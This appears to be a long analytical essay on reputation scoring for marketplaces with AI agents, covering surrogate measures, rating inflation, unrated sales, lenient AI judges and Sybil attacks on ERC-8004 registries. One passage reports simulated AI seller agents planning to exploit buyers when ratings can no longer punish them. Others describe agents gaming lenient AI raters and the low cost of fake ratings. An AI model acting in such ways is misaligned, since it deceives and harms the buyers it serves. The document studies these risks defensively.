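This last possibility also applies to marketplaces. A shop owner who receives a clumsy translation may ask a lawyer to check it, and so avoid a loss that a smoother translation would have caused. The vendor's clients would then have good outcomes partly because their first impressions were bad. A marketplace that follows up on outcomes should ask whether anyone else corrected the work.

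### When an early measure can stand in for a late one

At online platforms, early results often agree with later ones, which reduces the need to wait. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. They largely agreed that a change to a service rarely looks good at first but turns out harmful later, or the reverse. The paper cites an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments, in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

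But the experts also named exceptions, including changes to signals of content quality. Facebook, for example, turned off some of its quality controls, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. Legal translation is more like this exception than the rule, because differences in quality between vendors take a long time to show. The platforms were also mostly comparing a measure with the same measure at a later date, which is easier than predicting a loss in euros from a star rating.

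Medical researchers have a formal test for this problem, because they often want to know whether a drug saves lives before enough patients have died to tell. They use an early measure, such as the size of a tumour, as a *surrogate* for the later outcome. In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a surrogate should capture the whole relationship between the treatment and the true outcome. If *W* is the treatment, *S* the early measure and *Y* the late outcome, the *Prentice criterion* is

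$$P(Y\mid S,W)=P(Y\mid S).$$

In a marketplace, the vendor takes the place of the treatment. Once you know that a contract received five stars, learning which vendor translated it should not change your estimate of the later loss. A marketplace could check this by comparing later losses between vendors on five-star contracts of similar difficulty. If 2% of one vendor's five-star contracts led to a loss and 8% of another's did, the ratings do not reflect an important difference between the vendors.

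The criterion fails if the vendor's work affects the outcome in a way that doesn't change the early measure, as with the liability clause. It can also fail when something hidden affects both the early measure and the outcome. For example, careful clients may send clearer instructions, which lead to better ratings, and also read their contracts more closely, which prevents losses. Ratings would then predict losses across past jobs, even if a vendor that raised its ratings through nicer formatting prevented no losses.

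In the worst case, a treatment improves the surrogate but harms the patient, even though better surrogate values usually go with better outcomes. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives the example of a drug for irregular heartbeats. Regulators approved the drug because it reduced irregular heartbeats, and patients with fewer of them were less likely to die of heart problems. Later trials found that the drug significantly increased the risk of dying of heart problems.

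Few measures pass the test in full. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the test a very high and probably unrealistic standard, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for medical trials, describes it as important in theory but of limited practical use. A surrogate can also pass for one treatment and fail for another, as *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* points out. Star ratings might therefore be good enough for price look-ups but not for contracts.

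A more practical approach is to combine several early measures. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) use older records that include both early and late results to work out how much weight to give each early measure when predicting the late result. They then apply those weights to the early results of a new treatment.

For contracts, the early measures could be the number of corrections the client requests in the first month and the number of times the other party asks what a clause means. Imagine that in older records each correction goes with an extra €150 of losses over the year, and each query with an extra €400. Vendor X averages 0.5 corrections and 0.1 queries per contract, and vendor Y averages 0.2 and 0.4. The predicted losses are

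$$\text{X: } 0.5\times150+0.1\times400=€115,\qquad \text{Y: } 0.2\times150+0.4\times400=€190,$$

plus the same constant for both. Vendor Y needs fewer corrections and may well have better ratings in the first month, but the index favours X.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job training programme from the 1980s. In Riverside County, officials had assigned people at random to the programme or to a control group, and researchers had followed them for nine years. The programme raised average employment over those years by 6.4 percentage points. The effect averaged 11.7 points over the first 18 months, then faded. An index that combined employment, earnings and welfare payments over the same 18 months, with weights from three other places, gave an estimate of 6.1 points for the full nine years.

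That is very close, but the method depends on two strong assumptions in addition to a fair comparison between the groups. The early measures together must satisfy the Prentice criterion, and they must predict the late outcome in the same way in the old and new data. Athey and colleagues tested the second assumption and found that it did not hold in their data, so the accuracy may have been partly luck. Without the first assumption, the 18-month data showed only that the effect lay between −18.6 and 12.4 points.

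*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) also reports encouraging results from a business setting. With more than the first month of data, estimates from such an index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. But choosing whom to target by revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice.

Hidden causes can still make an index's predictions wrong. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that a change could raise early engagement and lower long-term retention even when the index predicts a benefit. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) extends the method to some of these cases, but needs its own assumptions.

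Vendors could also learn to influence the index. One expert at the workshop described a company that finds that users who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and so sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 as well as it did. A translation vendor could similarly receive fewer correction requests by making them harder to submit. The marketplace therefore has to keep following some jobs to the end, even when the index works well. Sigerson and colleagues reach the same conclusion about platforms, and add that even a few long experiments are very valuable.

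### What waiting costs

A marketplace that asks for ratings after six months will receive fewer of them. The reliability formula used earlier shows when the later ratings still track the outcome better. Suppose a vendor would receive either 60 ratings on delivery day, whose average can correlate with the outcome at 0.3 at most, or 10 ratings after six months, with a maximum of 0.6. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.2 in both cases, the early score correlates with the outcome at 0.29 and the late one at 0.51. With only two late ratings, the correlation would be 0.35, still higher than that of the early score.

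Late ratings are also likely to be noisier, because more has happened in the meantime. The supplier may have gone bankrupt, or the shop owner may have negotiated her way out of the clause. If this reduces the reliability of a single late rating to 0.05, ten of them still give a correlation of 0.35. These figures are invented, but they suggest that losing many replies is acceptable if the remaining ones measure something much closer to the outcome.

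The calculation works only if the people who reply are typical of each vendor's clients. If one vendor reminds its happy clients to answer and another doesn't, the comparison will be wrong however many answers arrive. AI agents might reduce this problem because an assistant can answer every request on the due date, though it can only report losses that somebody has told it about.

A harder problem is that a late rating may accurately describe a vendor agent that has since changed. If owners replace the model behind an agent at a constant rate, every 180 days on average, the chance that the agent still uses the same model is 93% after 14 days and 26% after 240 days.

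Such a rating still has some value. The same owner may choose the next model about as carefully as the last and keep the same upstream vendors. An owner who expects bad outcomes to appear on the record eventually also has a reason to prevent them, though this incentive is weaker if the owner has closed the account or opened another. A marketplace could record which version did each job and check whether the outcomes of old versions predict those of new ones.

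New vendors would also have no score for months. A marketplace could show their early ratings or an index as a provisional score, clearly dated, and replace it as outcomes come in.

### Revised ratings, follow-up questions and return counts

The easiest way to include later information is to let raters change their ratings, as ERC-8004 does indirectly, but few raters may bother. Take the two vendors from earlier, with hidden faults in 10% and 2% of their contracts, and assume that every contract gets five stars on delivery. After a year, 78% of the faults have surfaced. If one in five of the affected clients changes the rating to one star, the averages become 4.94 and 4.99, a difference a buyer would hardly notice. Letting clients revise their ratings also lets vendors press unhappy clients to raise them.

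A follow-up question works better because it also reaches clients who wouldn't have come back on their own. The marketplace could pick 200 clients of each vendor at random and ask them after a year whether any misunderstanding of the contract had cost them money. If everyone answered, about 16 of the first vendor's clients and about 3 of the second's would say yes. But the question has to reach the principal, and an agent marketplace may know only the delegating agent.

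Shops can also count what customers do instead of asking for their opinion. Amazon labels some products "frequently returned". According to an Amazon moderator in *Frequently Returned Item Badge*, a thread on Amazon's seller forum, the company compares a product's return rate with that of similar products in the same category. It removes the label automatically when the product's rate is back in line with the others.

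A return count covers every unit sold, including those whose buyers would never write a review, and sending something back takes more effort than choosing a number of stars. HotHardware's *Amazon Starts Posting Warnings On Frequently Returned Items And It's About Time* reported that Amazon's label for frequently returned items had appeared on several products with high ratings. The label gives buyers a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that the ratings were wrong, since a good product may be returned because its description was misleading.

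Customers also return products for reasons other than poor quality. In *Frequently Returned Item*, another thread on the forum, the seller of a medical product with 4.3 stars complained that customers bought several sizes, kept the one that fitted and returned the rest, giving poor quality as the reason. An Amazon employee replied that buyers do sometimes give the wrong reason. Comparing products within a category helps only if the other products also come in sizes.

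For AI agents, the nearest equivalent is a count of refunds. It could work well for software that fails in its first week. It would not have included the shop owner's contract, because she had no reason to ask for her money back until eight months later, long after most refund periods end. A better measure for translations might be how often clients later pay someone else to correct the work, although the marketplace could count this only if they hired the second translator there too.

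Amazon's label is also relative to the category, so if every translation vendor made the same number of legal errors, none would get a label. A shop owner who has already decided to use an AI translator can use such a label to help pick one, but if she is still choosing between an AI translator and a lawyer, she needs the error rate itself.

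## Test whether high scores still separate good vendors from bad

Buyers use star ratings to compare vendors, much as Amazon's label for returns compares products within a category. The comparison helps only if good and bad vendors get different ratings. If the shop owner finds forty translation vendors with 4.9 stars or more on a marketplace, the score can't help her choose between them, even if every rating came from a real customer.

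A client who gives five stars to a decent translation can't give a higher score to an excellent one. *The Consequences of Rating Inflation on Platforms*, by Aziz, Li and Telang, describes two signs of rating inflation, a rising average rating and falling variance across listings. The harm comes from the falling variance, because similar scores make it harder to tell good vendors from bad.

Entropy puts a rough number on the loss. If a share *p* of all ratings are five stars, finding out whether a particular rating is five stars gives a buyer at most

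$$H=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. This comes to 0.91 bits when 33% of ratings are five stars, 0.61 when 85% are, and 0.08 when 99% are.

But a market in which 99% of jobs really go well would give the same 0.08, so a high share of top marks is only a reason to look further. More useful checks are whether the same quality of work earns more stars than it used to, and whether raters report problems in private that they leave out of their public ratings.

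### Rising ratings in five marketplaces

In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) found that average ratings had risen in five online marketplaces, two for freelance work and one each for home rentals, rentals of a durable item, and services. In the freelance market they studied in detail, the average rating rose from 3.74 stars in early 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of five-star ratings rose from 33% to 85% in six years.

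Clients may have become happier, for example because freelancers improved or the site got better at matching freelancers with jobs. To distinguish this from falling standards, the researchers compared the star ratings with other signs of satisfaction that raters had less reason to inflate.

The 2019 working paper describes a program that learned to predict stars from the wording of 1,492 reviews from the earliest quarter. When the researchers applied it to later reviews, the predicted average rose from 3.96 to 4.25 stars, while the actual average rose to 4.86. By this estimate, 68% of the rise came from lower standards. The estimate was 57% when the program was trained on reviews from a later period. Clients also gave more stars over time when they wrote the same sentences. Those who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015, according to the 2020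 version of the paper.

The estimates are too low if written praise became inflated too. But they could be too high, because a program that predicts imperfectly tends to stay close to the average of the reviews it learned from.

Private ratings are more convincing evidence because they don't depend on a prediction. In April 2013 the site began asking clients whether they would hire the same freelancer again, and promised not to show anyone the answer. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", yet fewer than 4% of public ratings in the same period were three stars or lower. Of the clients who answered "definitely not", 28% publicly gave four stars or more. Hardly anyone gave a good private answer and a bad public rating. The site later switched to a private scale from 0 to 10, and over the following months the average private rating fell while the average public rating for the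 same jobs rose slightly.

Public ratings also became less useful for telling freelancers apart. Differences between freelancers explained 68% of the variation in ratings in 2007 but only 30% in 2016, so the reliability of a single rating fell from about 0.68 to 0.30. By the formula used earlier, an average with a reliability of 0.9 needed about 4 ratings in 2007 and 21 in 2016. Both reliabilities are probably too high, because some freelancers had only two ratings in a quarter, and some of the noise in those ratings was counted as differences between freelancers. Requiring more ratings per freelancer reportedly gave much the same trend.

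### Why raters spare the seller

Filippas and colleagues explain the rise by what a bad rating costs. It reduces the seller's income, and the client bears part of that loss through complaints, lost cooperation or guilt. In the model in their 2019 paper, a client who has received bad work gains *b* from rating it honestly. If the seller would lose Δ*w* in income and a share *c* of that loss falls back on the client, the client rates honestly only when

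$$b>c\,\Delta w.$$

The seller's loss depends on how other clients rate. Let θ be the share of good sellers, and let *q*<sub>H</sub> and *q*<sub>L</sub> be the chances that a good and a poor seller do a job well. If *k* is the overall chance of a bad job and *p* is the share of clients who report bad jobs honestly, then

$$\Delta w=\frac{\theta(1-\theta)(q_H-q_L)^2}{k-pk^2}.$$

For example, suppose half the translation vendors do 90% of their jobs well and the other half do 50% well. A good job is worth €100, a bad one is worth nothing, and clients pay a job's expected value, based on the vendor's latest rating. If honesty is worth €2 to each client and *c* is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the market settles with about 28% of clients reporting bad work.

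| Clients who report bad work | Good ratings | Chance the vendor is good after a good rating | Chance after a bad rating | Cost of a bad rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 64% | 17% | €19.05 |
| 28% | 92% | 53% | 17% | €14.53 |

Without any rating, a vendor has a 50% chance of being good, so in the second row a buyer learns almost nothing from a good rating. A bad rating is as informative as before, because nobody in the model rates good work as bad. The buyer should therefore count bad ratings. After 100 jobs, a good vendor would have about 3 and a poor one about 14, which is still a clear difference. This only works if clients are equally willing to report bad work by every vendor.

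The model doesn't fully match the researchers' explanation of why ratings keep rising. They argue that a low rating hurts the seller more as the average rises. In the model, a low rating hurts the seller less as fewer clients report bad work, which slows the inflation. Their argument needs a scale with more than two steps. Four stars is a good mark when the average is 3.74 and a warning when it is 4.85, so a client who wants to spare the seller then has to give five.

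In March 2015 the freelance site announced that it would use the private ratings to calculate a new public score. It updated each freelancer's score only after five new ratings, so that freelancers couldn't tell who had given which rating. The private ratings should have changed little if clients had only feared retaliation, but started to rise if clients were reluctant to damage a freelancer's prospects.

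Clients' ratings rose immediately, while the ratings predicted from their written reviews hardly changed. The gap between the two grew by only 0.13 points on the ten-point scale at first, but it kept growing by about 0.011 points a month. The average rating was about 9.1, and at that rate it would reach the maximum in about seven years, although the rise would probably slow first. The result supports the idea that ratings rise partly because clients are reluctant to harm freelancers, although some clients may still have worried that a freelancer would guess who they were.

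Reluctance to harm a person doesn't fully explain rating inflation, because ratings of products inflate too. Janssen and Ribar (2025), in *Expertise, accuracy, and reputation inflation in the wine market*, found that the average rating on the wine site Vivino rose from 3.67 to 3.86 between 2014 and 2020, while the ratings predicted from the written reviews stayed flat. Ratings rose more among expert reviewers (0.20 points) than among others (0.15). A marketplace therefore shouldn't assume that its ratings are safe from inflation just because its vendors are software.

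### Unhappy buyers who leave no rating

Many dissatisfied buyers leave no rating rather than an inflated one. Nosko and Tadelis (2015) studied this on eBay in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*. About 65% of buyers left feedback, and the median seller had 100% positive ratings. In October 2011, buyers gave negative feedback on only 0.39% of US sales but opened a formal dispute over more than 1%, although a dispute takes far more effort.

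Nosko and Tadelis therefore divided each seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's sales, including those without a rating. Their example compares two sellers whose public records are identical:

| | Seller A | Seller B |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 120 | 150 |
| Positive ratings | 99 | 99 |
| Negative ratings | 1 | 1 |
| Sales without a rating | 20 | 50 |
| Positive share of ratings | 99% | 99% |
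| Positive share of sales | 82.5% | 66% |

Seller B is probably worse. Across eBay, the positive share of sales averaged 64% and varied widely between sellers, and buyers had fewer bad experiences with sellers whose share was higher. Buyers couldn't calculate this share because eBay didn't show them the number of sales.

The researchers then tested the measure in an experiment that ran for almost three weeks from mid-December 2011. For a random 10% of US traffic, eBay moved sellers with a higher positive share of sales further up the search results. Among users who saw only one of the two rankings, 61.9% of those shown the new one bought again within 180 days, compared with 61.6% of those shown the old one. The new ranking did not reduce purchases during the experiment.

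The effect is small partly because the change only slightly raised the average positive share of the sellers people bought from, from 61.6% to 62.3%. The estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.1 points when the researchers accounted for users' past purchases and searches. Such adjustments should make little difference in a randomised experiment of this size, so the 0.3 figure deserves some caution. The effect was clearer among people who had bought little on eBay before, which fits the researchers' view that newcomers judge the whole site by their first few purchases.

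This is unusually good evidence for a reputation measure because the outcome was what buyers did months later. People who regret a purchase have a reason to stay away from eBay, though a buyer may come back without having been well served.

Arbel (2019), in *Reputation Failure*, gives a general reason why so many customers stay silent. A review is a public good, because the reviewer does the work and strangers get the benefit. Reviews therefore accumulate slowly and come mostly from people with some other motive. Arbel argues that customers with very good or very bad experiences are the most likely to write, so middling experiences go unreported. Arbel also argues that some reviewers misstate what happened to make themselves look better or to gain something.

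On eBay, though, many people with bad experiences stayed silent too. A likely reason is that negative feedback was not anonymous. Nosko and Tadelis mention one seller who phoned and threatened a buyer, and another who sued. Arbel's account probably fits product reviews better, because reviewers can be harsh without hearing from anyone.

Publishing the share of sales that received positive feedback could spoil the measure. Nosko and Tadelis expect that sellers would harass buyers who had not left feedback, so they recommend keeping the measure private and using it only to rank search results.

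### How quickly biased ratings can still identify a seller

*Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2023) reaches a much more optimistic conclusion about eBay. In its simulation, a buyer could identify a seller's type correctly 95% of the time after 25 sales, about 17 of them rated. Guessing that every new seller was the better type would have been right 69% of the time.

A seller's "type" here is permanently either high quality or "not-so-good", and the two types differ only in how often a buyer has a good experience. The researchers took these rates from a survey of 1,000 online shoppers in the US, whose average estimates were 88% for high-quality sellers and 49% for not-so-good ones.

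A gap that wide makes the two types of seller fairly easy to tell apart. If every buyer rated honestly and there were equal numbers of both types, about a dozen ratings would be enough for 95% accuracy. If the weaker sellers satisfied 84% of buyers instead of 49%, it would take about 800. The simulation therefore supports using ratings to avoid bad sellers more than using them to choose between good ones.

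The buyers in the simulation also see which sales have no rating, and they know how the bias works. When a sale doesn't change a buyer's opinion of the seller, the chance of a rating is 74% after a good experience and 7% after a bad one, so a missing rating is a strong hint that something went wrong. eBay doesn't show buyers the missing ratings, so the 95% figure is closer to what eBay could work out than to what its buyers could. Hui and colleagues don't really contradict Nosko and Tadelis, who also found that unrated sales contain much of the information.

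An AI vendor's quality may not stay fixed. Its owner can replace the model behind it, and the agent may behave well only while it benefits from doing so. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) examined the intentions of AI sellers in a simulated market where reputation was the only safeguard. Every seller planned to exploit buyers near the end, when a bad rating could no longer hurt it, and about 43% showed signs of exploiting the opening rounds, before feedback had built up. These are plans, and real markets seldom have a known last round. But an owner who intends to close an account next week is in a similar position, and 25 good ratings from last month would not reveal that plan.

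Hui and colleagues' types differ in the experiences buyers have with them, which is a further limit in the shop owner's case because her experience with the translation was good for eight months.

### What changes when agents do the rating

Several causes of biased human ratings should matter less for agents. The shop owner's assistant can rate every job automatically, so it doesn't need a motive to leave a rating. It also doesn't feel awkward about giving a low mark or get upset by an angry call from a vendor.

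AI buyers can still leave sales unrated if a market's designers allow it. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), another simulated market, AI buyers vote a seller up or down or abstain, and the seller's reputation is the share of upvotes among the last ten votes. Abstentions don't count toward this score, just as unrated sales don't count toward eBay's. Ten votes are also too few to separate good sellers from very good ones. A seller with a 95% chance of an upvote on each vote has a perfect score about 60% of the time, and a seller with an 80% chance has one about 11% of the time.

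A marketplace that handles payments can show how many of a vendor's completed jobs received no rating. A buyer can't get this from the ERC-8004 registries alone, because they record feedback rather than completed jobs, and almost none of the feedback records identify a task. An assistant whose owner has switched ratings off leaves no rating whether the job went well or badly, so the marketplace should count missing ratings only from agents that normally leave them.

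Retaliation against low ratings may also return. Until 2008, eBay sellers could give buyers negative ratings, and many answered a bad rating with one of their own. The freelance site in Filippas and colleagues' study prevented this by hiding both ratings until both sides had rated or 14 days had passed. An ERC-8004 rating appears on a public ledger under the rater's wallet, so a vendor can see at once who gave it a low mark. If the assistant's owner also sells services through the same identity, the vendor could hire it for a trivial job and rate it badly. The vendor could also refuse the assistant's next order. The owner would then have a reason to make the assistant rate more generously.

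### AI raters that approve too much

Many AI raters are lenient even without pressure from vendors. *OSReward* (2026) tested AI judges that decide whether an agent has completed a task on a computer. Most accepted nearly everything, including failures. Accepting an incomplete task was the most common error of every judge and accounted for two thirds of all errors. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) uses the term *agreeableness bias* for this tendency of AI judges to usually recognise good work but seldom reject bad work.

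A simple model from *Judging the Judges* (2024) helps to show when leniency matters. The judge applies the criteria correctly with probability *P*<sub>c</sub>. Otherwise it ignores the quality of the work and approves it with probability *P*<sub>+</sub>. The approval rates are then

$$\text{good work: } P_c+(1-P_c)P_+,\qquad \text{bad work: } (1-P_c)P_+.$$

The difference between the approval rates for good and bad work is *P*<sub>c</sub>, however generous the judge is when not paying attention. If *P*<sub>c</sub> is 0.5, a lenient judge might approve 95% of good work and 45% of bad work, and a stricter one 75% and 25%. The gap is 50 percentage points in both cases, so a marketplace most needs its raters to pay attention.

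More ratings can make up for a judge that misses most faults, if it treats all vendors alike. If two vendors have noticeable faults in 2% and 10% of their jobs, a buyer would need roughly 80 ratings from careful judges to tell which is which with 95% accuracy. If the judges catch only a quarter of the faults, the buyer would need about 350. That would be a lot to ask of human customers, but agents could supply that many quickly.

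Leniency does more damage when it depends on how the work looks. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) found that AI judges of software gave too much credit for clear names, tidy structure and helpful comments, and too little weight to faults that appear only when the program runs. In one case the judge gave 4 out of 5 and a human gave 2. According to the paper, an optimiser can exploit an error that runs in a consistent direction. If an owner adjusts a vendor to raise its score, the vendor could learn to make bad work look tidy, and extra ratings would then only confirm the wrong ranking.

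Some AI raters are strict. *OSReward* also found a smaller group of strict judges, including GPT-5.2, and *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models systematically overcorrect when judging whether code meets its requirements. The AI judges of OpenHands sessions were harsher than the users. A vendor's score may therefore depend partly on which models its customers use. A marketplace can reduce this problem by comparing each rating with the same rater's usual rating for similar work.

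Asking several copies of one model to rate the same delivery helps very little. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the votes of judges based on the same Qwen3 model. *Beyond Consensus* also found that ordinary voting did not solve the problem. It proposes testing judges on work of known quality and then correcting their ratings.

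A marketplace could build such a test from old translations that lawyers have checked, a few of which contain serious errors. Each delegating agent would rate the translations without knowing which ones had the errors. Its *P*<sub>c</sub> is the share of good translations it approves minus the share of bad ones it approves. The marketplace could give little weight to ratings from agents whose *P*<sub>c</sub> is near zero.

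The marketplace should repeat the test whenever a widely used assistant switches to a new model. Standards on the freelance site slipped over years, but a model update could change the standards of thousands of AI raters overnight. If the same faulty translation gets three stars before the update and five after it, the marketplace should adjust for the difference before combining the old and new ratings.

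## Check that the ratings come from real and independent raters

A marketplace can correct for lenient raters only if they are real. Suppose the owner of the translation agent opens 200 accounts and gives the agent five stars from each. The shop owner's assistant would see what looks like 200 satisfied customers. Ratings from real customers may also add little information if their assistants all make the same mistakes, so a marketplace has to check that its raters are both real and independent.

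The 200 accounts are Sybil identities. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) describes the problem in computer networks that give the same task to several machines as a safeguard. The safeguard fails if one party secretly runs all the machines, and averaging many ratings fails in the same way.

### How accounts could prove that they are separate

Douceur showed that without a trusted authority, the only direct way for two accounts to prove they belong to different parties is to do something that one party couldn't do alone. For example, a marketplace could make every new account solve a puzzle that takes a laptop a minute. An owner with the computing power of 500 laptops could pass as 500 customers. If accounts can take the test at different times, one laptop is enough for any number of accounts, because it can finish one puzzle and start the next.

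If existing members vouch for new ones instead, an attacker who controls enough accounts to meet the vouching requirement can admit an unlimited number of others. Douceur concluded that a large network could prevent this only if all members had nearly equal resources and the network tested everyone at once, which he considered unrealistic.

A company that runs a marketplace can act as the trusted authority and check raters' payment cards or identity documents. *Distributed Computing Column 43* notes that tying accounts to real people is often the hardest part, because it requires private information. It also notes that Amazon's recommendations are vulnerable to fake accounts.

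With AI agents, the marketplace also has to decide what counts as one rater. A company may honestly run a thousand assistants, each with its own wallet, but their ratings all serve one principal. Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting influence per principal instead of per wallet, which would stop the company from outvoting everyone else.

### Which scoring rules can resist Sybils

If a marketplace can't keep Sybils out, it might still choose a scoring rule that gives them no advantage. In 2005, Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman worked out when this is possible. In their model, accounts report how much they trust each other, and a *reputation function* turns these reports into scores. An attacker can split one account into several and divide the trust it has received among them.

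A reputation function is *value-sybilproof* if attackers can't raise their scores by adding fake accounts, and *rank-sybilproof* if they can't use fake accounts to overtake anyone. It is *symmetric* if scores depend only on the pattern of trust, so that swapping the names of two accounts swaps their scores. Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric function is rank-sybilproof. According to Loiseau's *Network Economics* (2016), this holds even if the attacker can add only one account.

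The intuition is that an attacker with enough accounts can build a copy of the whole network, including its most trusted member. A symmetric function can't tell the copy from the original, so it must give both the same score. The result doesn't apply to useless functions, such as one that gives everybody the same score. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) points out that it also concerns a single global score that everyone sees.

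A plain average of ratings counts every wallet equally, so it offers no protection against fake raters. A buyer can instead start from accounts they already have reason to trust. The shop owner might begin with her lawyer and two businesses she knows, then follow their recommendations to other raters and vendors.

Even then, a vendor can sometimes improve its rank by opening a second account. One method, *max-flow*, scores a vendor by the most trust that can flow to it from the starting point, with a limit on how much each recommendation can carry. Suppose 5 units can flow directly to vendor A and 3 to vendor B, and A can pass up to 4 of its units on to B. A scores 5 and B scores 7. If A moves its recommendation of B to a second account that nobody trusts, B's score falls to 3, and A ranks first with its own score unchanged.

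Max-flow is therefore value-sybilproof but not rank-sybilproof, as Loiseau says, although Stannat and colleagues describe it as both. *PathRank* is both. It ranks vendors by the shortest path of trust from the starting point, where stronger trust makes a step shorter. The shortest path to a higher-ranked vendor can't run through a lower-ranked one, so the lower-ranked vendor can't break that path.

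Stannat and colleagues add that an attacker can profit without outranking anyone. If an owner lists the same translation agent under 40 names, each with a decent score, the 40 listings together may win more business than one excellent listing. Personal starting points help only buyers who have some. A shop owner who knows nobody on the marketplace must use someone else's list of trusted raters, so the scores she sees are only as reliable as that list.

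### What Xiong and colleagues found in the ERC-8004 records

Xiong and colleagues examined every feedback record on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the launch of the ERC-8004 registries to 13 May 2026. They set four conditions that a score must meet to be trustworthy when some raters are dishonest, and concluded that the registry met none.

The ratings must first measure the same thing on the same scale, or their average has no clear meaning. On Ethereum, raters used the tag "review" for scores out of 5 and for scores out of 100, so a 4 could be a good score or a very bad one. On Base, 730 records with values above 100 showed an agent's revenue instead of a rating.

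Raters also shouldn't be able to move the score as far as they like with a few hostile ratings. The registry accepts numbers far outside any normal rating scale, and its built-in summary is a plain mean. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 records averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero.

The third condition is that each rating reflects a real transaction. Almost no record includes evidence of one, so the researchers checked whether raters on Base had ever made the type of payment that agents normally use there. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback. That 6.2% may include raters who never paid the agent they rated, because a payment to anyone counted. Some of the other raters may have used a free service or paid in another way.

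Finally, manipulating a score should cost more than it can earn. On Base, one rating cost a median of $0.0027 in network fees. The median agent with traceable payments had received $0.70, 259 times as much. Past income is only a rough guide to what a better score would bring in, but at that price a manipulator needs very little extra business to profit.

To find Sybils, the researchers looked up which wallet first funded each rater's wallet, and flagged raters whose funding traced back to the same source.

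| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Records without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Raters flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged raters | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
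| Median cost of one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

A shared source of funds doesn't prove a shared owner. Honest, unrelated raters could look connected because they got their first coins from the same platform or withdrew money from the same exchange. The method also misses anyone who funds each wallet from a different source. The percentages are therefore estimates that could be too high or too low.

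The behaviour of some groups is harder to explain innocently. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets, each of which gave a score of 100 to ten agents. All but one then became inactive. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets with a common funder submitted 21,863 ratings of 312 agents. These ratings made up about three quarters of all feedback on that chain, and 73% of them were exactly 70.

Flagged ratings sometimes lowered agents' scores. Among Ethereum agents that also had other feedback, the flagged ratings raised the median score by 11 points. On BNB Smart Chain, they lowered it by 9. Some of the low flagged ratings may have been attacks on competitors, but a script that gives every agent 70 would also lower the score of an agent that deserves 90.

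### How many fake ratings it takes

A marketplace can block absurd values by limiting ratings to a range from 0 to 100. An attacker then needs several top ratings. Suppose a vendor has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, and its owner wants an average of τ. After *k* ratings at the maximum, *v*<sub>max</sub>, the average is at least τ when

$$\frac{nm+k\,v_{\max}}{n+k}\geq\tau,
\qquad\text{so}\qquad
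k=\left\lceil n\,\frac{\tau-m}{v_{\max}-\tau}\right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. A vendor with 10 ratings averaging 80 needs 10 × (90 − 80)/(100 − 90) = 10 fake ratings to reach 90. At the median fees, they would cost 2.7 cents on Base and 55 cents on Ethereum. To reach 95, the vendor would need 30.

Most agents in the registries have so little feedback that they would need fewer top ratings to reach a score of 90. On each of the three chains, one would have been enough for the median agent, and five or fewer would have been enough for between 68% and 88% of agents.

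Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the mean with a median or a similar measure that extreme values can't dominate. This helps most when a vendor has many ratings just below the target. If 1,000 honest customers all gave 89, an attacker would need 100 top ratings to raise the mean to 90, but 1,000 to raise the median that far. If 10 customers all gave 80, the attacker would need 10 fake ratings with either measure. Even 1,000 ratings on Base would cost only about $2.70, so a better formula can't make up for nearly free identities.

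### Filtering the raters

In the ERC-8004 specification, De Rossi and colleagues warn that an unfiltered average of ratings is open to Sybil attacks. They expect other services to build reputations for the raters, so that buyers can count only the ratings they trust. In the live version, anyone who requests the built-in summary has to supply a list of raters.

This defence makes sense in principle because it lets each buyer choose a starting point, as Cheng and Friedman's result requires. But someone has to produce the list of raters, and Xiong and colleagues found that the services expected to rate the raters did not yet exist. Until they do, an agent that needs a quick answer may request a list of everyone who has rated the vendor and pass it back to the registry, which gives the unfiltered average again.

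A simple filter would count only raters who can prove that they paid. This would have removed most of the feedback on Base, but a vendor's owner can still pose as a customer and pay. If a translation costs €40 and the marketplace takes 5%, the owner gets back all but €2 of each fake payment. Ten fake ratings then cost €20 plus network fees, which is far more than 2.7 cents but still little for a business that charges €40 per translation. If the two wallets can pay each other directly, the owner avoids the €2 fee too.

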